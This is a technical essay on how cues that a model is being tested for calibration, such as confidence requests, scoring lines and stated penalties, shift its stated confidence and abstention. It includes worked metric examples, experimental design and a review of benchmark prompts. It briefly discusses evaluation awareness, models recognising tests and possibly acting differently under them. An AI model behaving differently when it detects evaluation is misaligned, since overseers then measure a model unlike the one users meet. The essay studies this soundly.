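# How cues that calibration is being tested change the confidence a language model shows

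## Stated confidence, calibration and the cues a prompt can carry

A language model's calibration is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. People who measure calibration usually ask the model how confident it is, often in a prompt that also explains how they will score the answers. Ordinary users seldom do either. A request for confidence, or a sign that someone is grading, might therefore change the uncertainty that a model reports or acts on, so that the measurement describes the model only under test conditions. Published figures are little help in checking this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the developers' reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,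 and found no calibration results in any of them.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. A user would type only the question. A researcher might add a request for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and might also add a penalty for wrong answers. For example, the prompt in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes the model as a "careful expert test-taker" who gains one point for a right answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and scores zero for replying ABSTAIN.

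A model might answer the plain question with a bare title, give the same title with "85%" when asked for a score, and reply ABSTAIN when the prompt includes the penalty. No single reply can show the model's calibration, because calibration describes many answers. Over several hundred questions, each wording would yield some measure of calibration, but the measures could disagree. The plain question produces the replies that users read, but without a number, and the model gives a score only because it was asked for one. The penalty produces a decision about whether to answer, made under stakes that no user had mentioned.

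### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Every calibration measure needs two things for each answer: a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives 90% confidence to five answers and 60% to the other five. Four of the 90% answers are right, and two of the 60% answers. The model is overconfident by 10 points in one group and by 20 in the other. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

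$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group, or bin, of answers with similar confidence, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

Real confidences rarely fall into two groups, so the analyst has to choose the bins. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used ten bins of equal width. The choice affects the result, though perhaps not by much. When Kim and Kang compared two confidence signals, using a different method to estimate ECE changed the difference between the signals by only 0.005 to 0.027.

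The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, the Brier score gives a right answer a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.81. The average penalty for the ten answers is 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

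Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

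The table keeps the same ten answers, six of them right, and changes only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Ten points more on each: 100% and 70% | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 95% for all ten | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0.50 |

A model that gives 60% confidence every time has a perfect ECE if 60% of its answers are correct, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) warned of this weakness in *Just Ask for Calibration* and therefore reported other metrics alongside ECE. The bottom row is an extreme case of saturation, in which confidence bunches near the top of the scale. A cue can improve ECE merely by pulling average confidence towards average accuracy, so comparing prompts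 also requires a measure of discrimination to show whether the model has become better at flagging its errors.

### Where the confidence comes from

A model's stated confidence is the easiest confidence signal to get, because it comes as text even from models whose internals are closed. It can also be informative. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models for an answer and a confidence together. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash. These figures are imprecise, because there were only 99 usable trivia questions and each model made fewer than ten errors.

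Models can use hedging words such as "probably" or "I believe" without being asked to, but researchers then have to convert those words into numbers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid crowd workers to rate how confident thousands of sentences sounded and trained a small model on the ratings. In their guidance to the workers, they scored a sentence beginning "I believe" at 60 out of 100 and one with "it might have been" at 30. Unprompted hedges seem to be a weak signal of whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging gave an AUROC of 0.56, not far above chance.

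A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns each a probability given the text before it. Token-probability confidence is calculated from these probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but analysts often take the geometric mean instead so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that this measures uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, the model divides probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" even though both are right.

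Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which avoids the problem of wording. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". However, the method requires an extra prompt, which itself looks rather like a marking exercise.

Agreement among repeated samples can be measured just by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answer recurs. Studies differ on how good a signal it is. Meyer and colleagues found it the weakest of their signals, with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors recurred in all three extra samples, because a misconception produces the same wrong answer each time. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), by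 contrast, agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, but required about ten times as much computation. The three extra samples used by Meyer and colleagues allow only four possible scores, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Abstention is an even coarser signal, since the model either answers or abstains, but it shows how the model acts on its uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B tended to answer when its separately measured confidence was above roughly 39% and to abstain below that, although the prompt set no threshold.

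Stated numbers and P(True) are available only if someone asks for them. Hedges, abstentions and agreement can all be measured in responses to the prompts a user would ordinarily type, and so can token probabilities where the provider reveals them. Only this second group of signals can therefore be used to compare test prompts with ordinary ones.

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples to state a confidence with its answer, and the stated numbers stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of problem. That year, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated when they chose among lettered options, but that replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Tian and colleagues later found that asking chat models trained on human feedback for their confidence often gave better calibration than using the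 models' probabilities. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, against 0.078 for agreement among ten samples, which the researchers used because the closed models hid their token probabilities. All three groups measured confidence under prompts that few users would write.

### Four kinds of cue

The most common cue is a request for confidence, which can take several forms. Tian and colleagues asked for the number together with the answer, in a second turn after the answer was fixed, or as a probability for each of several guesses. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one cut its ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. A claim about the effect of "asking for confidence" should therefore include the wording of the request.

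A prompt can also include a statement that someone will score the answers or the confidence. For example, "We will grade your confidence for calibration" shows what the examiner cares about without specifying a penalty for any particular mistake.

A stated penalty for wrong answers sets how likely an answer must be to be right before answering beats abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that evaluations should state such rules in the prompt, because a model otherwise has no indication of how much caution the grader wants, and no single model will do best at every unstated threshold. The tester in such an evaluation wants to see whether the model responds to the cue, so the cue does not contaminate the test.

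The remaining kind of cue doesn't mention scoring. Lettered options, a rigid answer format or a line about being an expert candidate may be enough for a model to infer that it is being tested. Models can often recognise tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) collects the evidence for this ability.

In practice, the cues appear together. The test-taker prompt described earlier contains a penalty, a request for a numerical confidence and an exam role. If a model responds differently to that prompt than to the plain question, the difference has at least three possible causes.

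### The answer, the uncertainty and the report

A cue can change the model's answer, its internal uncertainty (whatever in its computation tracks the chance of being right), or only the confidence it states.

There is fairly good evidence that simply asking a model for its confidence has little effect on its answers. In *Darmok* (2026), a study of cryptic crosswords, removing the request left the answer identical in 98.4% of comparable cases for a Gemini model and 95.9% for a Claude model. Repeating an unchanged prompt gave identical answers in 99.7% and 96.7% of cases, so the request added little to the usual variation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, likewise found no change in accuracy when they dropped the request across 30 open models. Other wording can have a larger effect. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto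 (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added phrases to trivia questions, and GPT-3 scored 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after a phrase about needing to double check. GPT-3 is a very old model, and the gap between hedged and emphatic phrases was much smaller in GPT-4, but the result shows that confidence language can't be assumed to leave answers unchanged.

Internal uncertainty is harder to measure, because the measurement can itself depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a prompt requesting a guess and a probability, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Most of the improvement in AUROC appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a short guess, with no mention of confidence, so it does not show that requesting a probability improved the model's sense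 of what it knows. A bare question invites full sentences, so a two-word answer probably gets little probability however sure the model is. Zhang and colleagues, whose prompts fixed the answer format throughout, found that removing the request for confidence made no significant difference to token probabilities in instruction-tuned models and a small difference in base models, which have had no such tuning.

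Stated confidence can change without a matching change in token probability. Zhang and colleagues tested three small models by placing a sentence of praise, criticism or nonsense before the question. Average stated confidence was 8.43 out of 10 without an added sentence, and rose to 8.81 after praise and 8.61 after criticism. Its correlation with token probability fell from 0.27 to 0.13 after praise and 0.15 after criticism. Nonsense also raised stated confidence, to 8.65, so encouragement alone does not explain the increase. Instructing the models to match their stated confidence to their own probabilities had no significant effect on average confidence or the correlation.

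How useful a test score is depends on which of these a cue changes. If a request only adds a number to the reply, the number is a fair guide to how far users should trust the answers, although users will not see it. If the request makes the model state doubts that it leaves out of ordinary replies, the score describes a more candid model than the one people use. If the cue changes the answers, even the accuracy figure is specific to the test prompt.

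Tao and colleagues ran a large-scale test similar to the opening example. They asked several models short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to hedge if uncertain, and with a request for a score from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Model | Plain question | Told to hedge if uncertain | Asked for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.20, 0.82 | 0.49, 0.49 |
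| GPT-5 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.72 |

Reporting 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 would be accurate but would mislead users about the replies they get by default. Neither cue worked for both models. The instruction to hedge changed Claude's results greatly but GPT-5's very little, while the request for a score helped GPT-5 separate right answers from wrong ones but left Claude at chance. The first two columns are safer to compare because both infer confidence from hedges, whereas the score column changes both the prompt and the way confidence is measured. Even in those two columns, the ECE figures leave out abstentions, so part of Claude's improvement could come from declining questions it would have got wrong. The "plain" prompt also asked for an answer of at most one sentence, which most users do not.

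## Setting up a comparison between scored and ordinary prompts

In the test by Tao and colleagues, asking for a score changed more than one thing at once. To learn what one cue does, an experimenter has to ask the model the same questions under prompts that differ only in that cue, grade all the replies the same way, and compare them question by question.

### Choosing the questions

The questions need answers that a grader can check, and such questions take work to produce. To build SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had two people answer each question independently and kept the 4,326 questions on which their answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of these, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Such faults do less harm to a comparison between prompts than to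 an absolute score, because they count against every prompt alike.

The difficulty of the questions needs more thought. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which probably makes those models look more overconfident than they would on unselected questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on questions with a wider spread of difficulty. The set had 500 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, including 50 from each tenth of PopQA's popularity range.

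The grader should not be told which prompt produced a reply, and it has to grade every style of reply accurately, since a plain question tends to get full sentences and a formatted prompt a bare name. A grader that makes more mistakes on full sentences would create a difference between prompts unrelated to confidence. Moon checked graders against 240 replies labelled blind. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of them, and a program that looked for listed answers and set phrases agreed on 83.8%.

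### Prompts that differ by one cue

The table shows what an experimenter could add, one step at a time, to the SimpleQA question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?"

| Condition | Text after the question | What the step from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Nothing | |
| Confidence requested | "Give your confidence from 0% to 100%." | The request for a number |
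| Control line | The request, then "I am typing this on a laptop on the train." | Extra text of any kind |
| Scoring mentioned | The request, then "I will grade your answer and your confidence for accuracy." | The mention of scoring, with length held equal |
| Penalty stated | The request and scoring line, then "A right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and 'I don't know' scores 0." | The points, together with permission to abstain |
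| Penalty size varied | The same text with a loss of 3 or 9 points | The size of the penalty |

The first step has to use signals that appear under both prompts, such as accuracy, abstention and hedging. The request for a confidence number should also come without other instructions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the request with an instruction to reason first and another to give "an honest reflection" of how likely the answer is to be right, so an effect of that prompt could come from the reasoning, the appeal to honesty or the request for a number.

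The control line is there because any added sentence can change stated confidence, as nonsense did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The control should match the scoring line in length and position and resemble something a user might write. "This is question 12 of 50" would be a poor choice because it suggests an exam.

The penalty line both introduces points and gives the model permission to say "I don't know". Permission alone can have a large effect. When Moon added a line that permitted abstention without setting a threshold, the models abstained on 55% of questions on average. When the prompt included a scoring rule that favoured answering only above a 75% chance of being right, they abstained on 20%. An extra condition that gives permission but doesn't mention points would separate the two effects.

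The table also shows the effect of adding each cue to those above it, which may differ from the cue's effect in other combinations. In Moon's study, stating a rule with a 50% threshold raised average abstention by 20 percentage points when the prompt left the form of the reply open, and by 39 points when another line limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". It is therefore worth also running the scoring line without the confidence request, especially since users who mention high stakes seldom ask for a percentage.

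### Why varying the penalty is not enough

An experiment that changes only the size of the penalty cannot show how mentioning a penalty affects confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, every prompt described the model as a test-taker and listed the points, and only the penalty changed, up to 100. Average stated confidence hardly changed, which is good evidence that the size of the penalty had little effect on it, but the effect of the exam setting remains unknown. If that setting had lowered confidence from 90% to 75%, the results would have been just as flat, at about 75% for every penalty.

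Moon included the missing condition, a prompt that stated no scoring rule. The models abstained on 4% of questions in that condition and on 24% when the prompt stated a rule with a 50% threshold. Raising the threshold to 90% should have made them more cautious, but abstention fell by 5.5 points. Without the no-rule condition, Moon would have seen only that small drop and missed the 20-point increase.

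A prompt that sets the penalty to zero can't replace an ordinary prompt with no scoring rule. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on the SimpleQA questions with and without stated rules. When the penalty was zero, the prompt included an instruction never to abstain. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly with that prompt and 37% when given the question alone.

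Kalai and colleagues also scored the replies to the plain questions under a penalty that the prompt didn't mention. The two sets of replies are therefore scored the same way, and only the prompt differs. With one point lost for each wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when it saw only the question and 0.18 when it also saw the rule. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.43 and 0.46. The paper's significance tests concern a method for reducing hallucinations, so the difference between prompts would need a separate test before anyone relied on it.

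### Lower confidence or better discrimination

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half its answers, of which 70% are right, and 80% confidence in the other half, of which 50% are right. It is overconfident by 20 points in the first half and 30 in the second, so its ECE is 0.25, and its Brier score is 0.295. If adding a scoring line to the prompt lowers every stated confidence by 15 points and changes nothing else, ECE falls to 0.10 and the Brier score to 0.2425, which looks like an improvement.

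The cue does not make the model's confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC is 0.60 before and after the cue, because subtracting the same amount from every score does not change their order.

The Brier score can be split to show where the improvement came from. If all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence, then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2+\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

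The cue reduces the first term, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.065 to 0.0125. The second term, which depends only on how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones, stays at 0.23.

A different cue might help the model better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In the last row of the table, the model gives 90% confidence to half of its answers, of which 90% are right, and 50% confidence to the other half, of which 30% are right. Average confidence and ECE are the same as after the uniform fall, and only the other two measures differ.

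| Effect of the cue | Stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 90% (70%) and 80% (50%) | 85% | 0.25 | 0.295 | 0.60 |
| Every number falls by 15 points | 75% (70%) and 65% (50%) | 70% | 0.10 | 0.2425 | 0.60 |
| The model sorts its answers better | 90% (90%) and 50% (30%) | 70% | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.81 |

Whether a uniform fall in confidence improves calibration depends on the questions. If the two halves had been 95% and 85% right, the model would have started slightly underconfident, and the same cue would have raised ECE from 0.05 to 0.20. Kim and Kang saw this dependence with token probabilities, which were much higher after a prompt that requested confidence than after the question alone. The prompt with the request gave lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations of model and dataset where accuracy was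 above 50%, and in none of those where it was below.

A uniform fall in confidence can still matter to someone who acts on the numbers. A reader who trusts any answer with at least 70% confidence would accept all the answers before the cue and only the better half after it. But the reader could get the same result without the cue by raising the cut-off to 85%.

### When the answer changes as well

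A cue can change the answer along with the confidence. Suppose a scoring line lowers average confidence by 4.8 points over 100 questions. The model gives the same answer on 90 of them, with 2 points less confidence, and a new answer on the other 10, with 30 points less confidence. The ten new answers account for 3 of the 4.8 points, although the average alone would look like a general loss of confidence.

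One solution is to grade the answers again under each prompt and pair each answer with its own confidence. This measures the full effect of the cue, so it is the right choice for finding out how much the model's behavior differs between testing and ordinary use. However, it can't show whether the model became less confident in any particular answer.

To compare confidence in the same answer across prompts, the experimenter has to collect the answer once, insert it into the reply under each of the other prompts, and let the model add only the confidence. Inserting the answer seems to have little effect on stated confidence. When Kim and Kang gave models back their own answers in this way, stated confidence changed by at most 2.2 points in any combination of model and dataset. But the answer must be copied exactly, because on TriviaQA, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the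 dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11.4 points.

Dropping the questions on which the answer changed probably removes those the model finds hardest, leaving an easier set that differs for each cue. Moon found that the way changed answers are handled can reverse a result. The analysis tested whether models declined more correct answers than they would have if they had followed their own predictions of what they knew. The main estimate was −0.059, which favours the models' decisions, though its interval just included zero. Two other ways of handling changed answers gave +0.079 and +0.021. A report should therefore give the share of answers that changed, next to the share that change when the same prompt runs twice.

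### How many questions

Since every question appears under every prompt, the analysis should start from the difference within each question. Some questions are much harder than others, and taking differences removes most of that variation. If the differences have a standard deviation σ, the number of questions needed to detect an average shift of δ is

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2=\left(\frac{2.8\times0.15}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 440$$

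The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The example uses a shift of 2 percentage points and assumes a standard deviation of 0.15, which a small pilot run can replace with an estimate. Halving the shift would quadruple the number of questions needed, to about 1,760.

Using different questions for each prompt would require many more questions. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, detecting the same shift would take about 2,450 questions per prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* used 128 questions per penalty on two of its three benchmarks. If differences varied as much as in the example, 128 questions would give 80% power only for shifts of nearly 4 points or more.

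Detecting a change in discrimination takes more questions than detecting a change in average confidence. With 440 questions, 60% answered correctly, an AUROC near 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05. Asking the same questions under both prompts narrows the interval for the difference between them, but an experiment just large enough to detect a shift in average confidence may still miss a useful change in AUROC.

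Intervals for ECE and AUROC usually come from resampling, because these metrics are not averages of per-question differences. Moon drew 2,000 resamples of the questions and used the same ones for every model and prompt, which preserves the pairing. Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. In both methods the unit is the question, so ten replies to one question do not count as ten questions.

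### Repeated replies and several wordings

Most chat models choose their words partly at random, so a single reply per question includes some noise. If the effect of the cue varies between questions with standard deviation τ, and replies to the same prompt vary with standard deviation s, then collecting k replies under each prompt gives per-question differences with variance

$$\sigma^2=\tau^2+\frac{2s^2}{k}$$

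With τ at 0.10 and s at about 0.08, one reply per question gives the σ of 0.15 used above. Five replies per question would cut the number of questions needed from about 440 to 245, but would raise the number of replies from 440 to 1,225 per prompt. Adding new questions is therefore more efficient than repeating old ones, as long as there are enough new ones. Repeats are necessary if confidence is measured by agreement between replies, and they help to show whether a changed answer is due to the cue or to chance.

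Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, ran their benchmark of 6,000 questions once per model. They justified this with ten repeat runs of several models, in which the overall score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That is a good reason to trust an overall score from one run, but not to assume that results on individual questions are stable, since gains on some can cancel losses on others. Moon, like Kim and Kang, avoided variation between runs by having the model always choose the most probable next token. This makes results easy to reproduce, but users normally get sampled replies, so a comparison with ordinary use should include runs at the default settings.

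Each cue also needs several wordings, because an effect found with only one might be specific to that wording. At the 75% threshold, Moon found 20% abstention with the original rule, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases, and 24% when the rule was expressed as point penalties. The 25-point spread is larger than the 16-point effect of stating the original rule. Testing only the least effective paraphrase would have shown an effect less than half as large. Four or five versions of each line, including the control line, would show whether an effect has the same direction under most of them. The report should list the result for each version as well as the average.

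### Fixing the analysis in advance

With five steps between prompts, four measures and three models, this design produces 60 comparisons. About three of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no cue had any effect. The experimenter should therefore choose the main comparison and the main measure before seeing any graded replies. The experimenter should also decide in advance how to handle missing confidence numbers and how to code abstentions, since either choice can change the result.

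Moon recorded the hypotheses and tests before the main run and computed a hash of the plan, a digital fingerprint that would expose later edits. Moon also logged every change and applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are more tests. The record is Moon's own, not a public registration, so it offers weaker protection than one held by someone else.

The plan also set limits for what would count as a meaningful effect. In one test, the prompt told the model how likely its answer was to be right, and Moon measured how far the model's decision followed the stated threshold, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The average was 0.037, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.039. This is clearly above zero but far below 0.10, the limit under which Moon had decided to treat the effect as practically absent. Such limits are necessary because, with large samples, almost any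 change in a prompt will have a detectable effect.

### The prompts of three current benchmarks

Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are often used to judge how well calibrated models are. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The prompts of all three benchmarks are public, and none mentions points.

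| Prompt | Confidence requested | Scoring mentioned | Abstention | Penalty for errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | No | Not mentioned | None |
| SimpleQA, calibration prompt | Yes | No | Discouraged by the words "best guess" | Optional, with a size the analyst chooses |
| AA-Omniscience | No | No | Invited, and ranked above a wrong answer | 1 point |

The prompt for Humanity's Last Exam has fields for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. It is therefore a "confidence requested" prompt with an explanation added. The phrase "answer choice" in the prompt is also a small implicit test cue, although only 24% of the questions are multiple choice.

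Phan and colleagues reported root-mean-square calibration errors from 50% for GPT-5 to 89% for GPT-4o. This measure gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. GPT-4o, one of those models, got 2.7% right, so it would have had to state about 3% confidence on average to be calibrated. The errors show that the models did not recognise how hard these questions were, but are a poor estimate of the models' overconfidence on the questions people usually ask.

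The grading model is instructed to record a confidence of 100 when a reply contains no score, so a model that declines to answer and leaves out the number counts as completely certain. If a cue made such replies more common, it would appear to raise confidence while making the model more cautious. An experimenter who reuses this grader should count replies without a score separately.

For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked models for a "best guess" and a confidence score in a fixed format. Models' stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. They also asked each question 100 times to measure how often a model gave the same answer, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. They used the same prompt for both measures, so neither result shows how well calibrated a model is when it sees only the question.

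Wei and colleagues also suggested an error penalty that is applied only during scoring. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, a model gets a positive total only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. The prompt does not mention the penalty, so a low total could mean either that the model misjudged its knowledge or that it had no reason to be so careful.

The AA-Omniscience prompt names the topic, limits the reply to the bare answer, and invites the model to make clear when it does not know. It adds that this is better than getting the answer wrong. The prompt thus combines permission to abstain with a ranking of outcomes, but it gives no indication of how much worse a wrong answer is. The score does put a number on it:

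$$\mathrm{OI}=100\cdot\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that is 60% likely to be right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering. It might reasonably interpret the prompt as advice to abstain, though, and would then miss out on those points by following it.

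Even with this invitation to abstain, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, according to Jackson and colleagues. If permission to abstain affects models like GPT-5 as it affected the small ones in Moon's study, they would give more wrong answers to users who type only the question. Running the same 6,000 questions with only the invitation removed from the prompt would show how many more.

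## Asking for a confidence number and checking that it is usable

Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA both ask for a confidence number, each in a single fixed wording. Anyone writing such a request has to choose the wording, the scale, whether the model gives the number with the answer or in a later turn, and whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Some of these choices change the number by a point or two, and others by more than 20 points. An experimenter testing the effect of a scoring cue should therefore fix these choices first and check on a few hundred pilot questions that the number carries information.

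### Wording and scale

Rewording the request for confidence moves the number much more than rewording the request for an answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tried both on four sets of factual questions. For each question they took the standard deviation of the stated confidence across the different prompts, and they subtracted the average from 1 to get a robustness score:

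$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{SD}_i$$

The confidence number typically varied by 1.4 points across ten versions of the request for an answer (robustness 0.986) and by 8.7 points across seven versions of the request for confidence (robustness 0.913). The figures for the answer request cover only prompts that produced the same answer as the default prompt, 64% of them on PopQA and 88% on TriviaQA.

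Some swings are very large even though the average is small. When asked which element takes its name from figures in Greek mythology, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to all ten prompts, but it stated 100% confidence after five and 0% after the other five.

Three of the seven versions of the confidence request used different numerical scales, two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered a list of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Part of the variation in confidence comes from converting phrases to numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "almost certain" as 95%, so a model that states 100% on a numerical scale and picks the top phrase on the list appears five points less confident on the list. The "certainty" version also asked for a number from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so it changed both the key word and the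 scale. In the larger models, confidence correlated well across numerical scales and key words but less well between numbers and phrases. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent.

Commercial models may be steadier when the prompt wording changes. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) reports a prompt-sensitivity check on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found "high consistency" in their stated confidence. This suggests that the models rank their answers in a similar order under different wordings, but one wording could still produce higher numbers throughout.

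Tool use may also affect calibration. When Kale turned on web search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale attributes the worse calibration to overconfidence, but with 90.7% of answers right, overconfidence can account for at most 0.093 of the ECE. Either GPT-5 also gave low confidence to many right answers, or the accuracy and the ECE were calculated on different sets of questions.

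The standard scale from 0 to 100 offers more values than models use. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses. Switching to a scale from 0 to 20 improved metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to what the model's task performance would allow. Narrowing the range too much made the confidence signal worse, and models kept choosing round numbers even when the scale had odd endpoints. A coarser scale seems to lose little, but it makes results harder to compare with benchmarks that use 0 to 100.

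### With the answer or in a second turn

There is little direct evidence on whether to ask for the confidence number with the answer or afterwards. Kim and Kang gave models back their own answers and found that stated confidence moved by at most 2.2 points, which suggests that it makes little difference whether the model has just generated the answer or been given it. However, the models still wrote the number straight after the answer, within the same reply, so the result does not show what happens when the request arrives in a new message. An experimenter can test this by keeping the answer fixed and asking for the number in each position.

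Asking for confidence in a second turn means the request can't affect the answer, which the model has already given. It also lets the experimenter ask the question on its own first, as a user would.

The wording of the request has to fit its place in the conversation, however. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small chat models on 524 trivia questions under two prompts. One told the model to state a percentage after its answer. The other listed ten categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain", and told the model to rate "the answer above". This was a system prompt, which comes before the conversation, so there was no answer above it. Five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right with this prompt, compared with 59% to 76% with the percentage prompt. The misplaced reference probably caused much of the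 drop in accuracy, though the prompt also prohibited reasoning and explanation.

### Whose answer the model rates

Models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed an answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message and then asked in three ways how confident the model was. The table shows how many points higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

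| Questions and models | P(True) | Percentage | Seven-point scale in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without the answer options, same models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K school mathematics, same models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA common misconceptions, same models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
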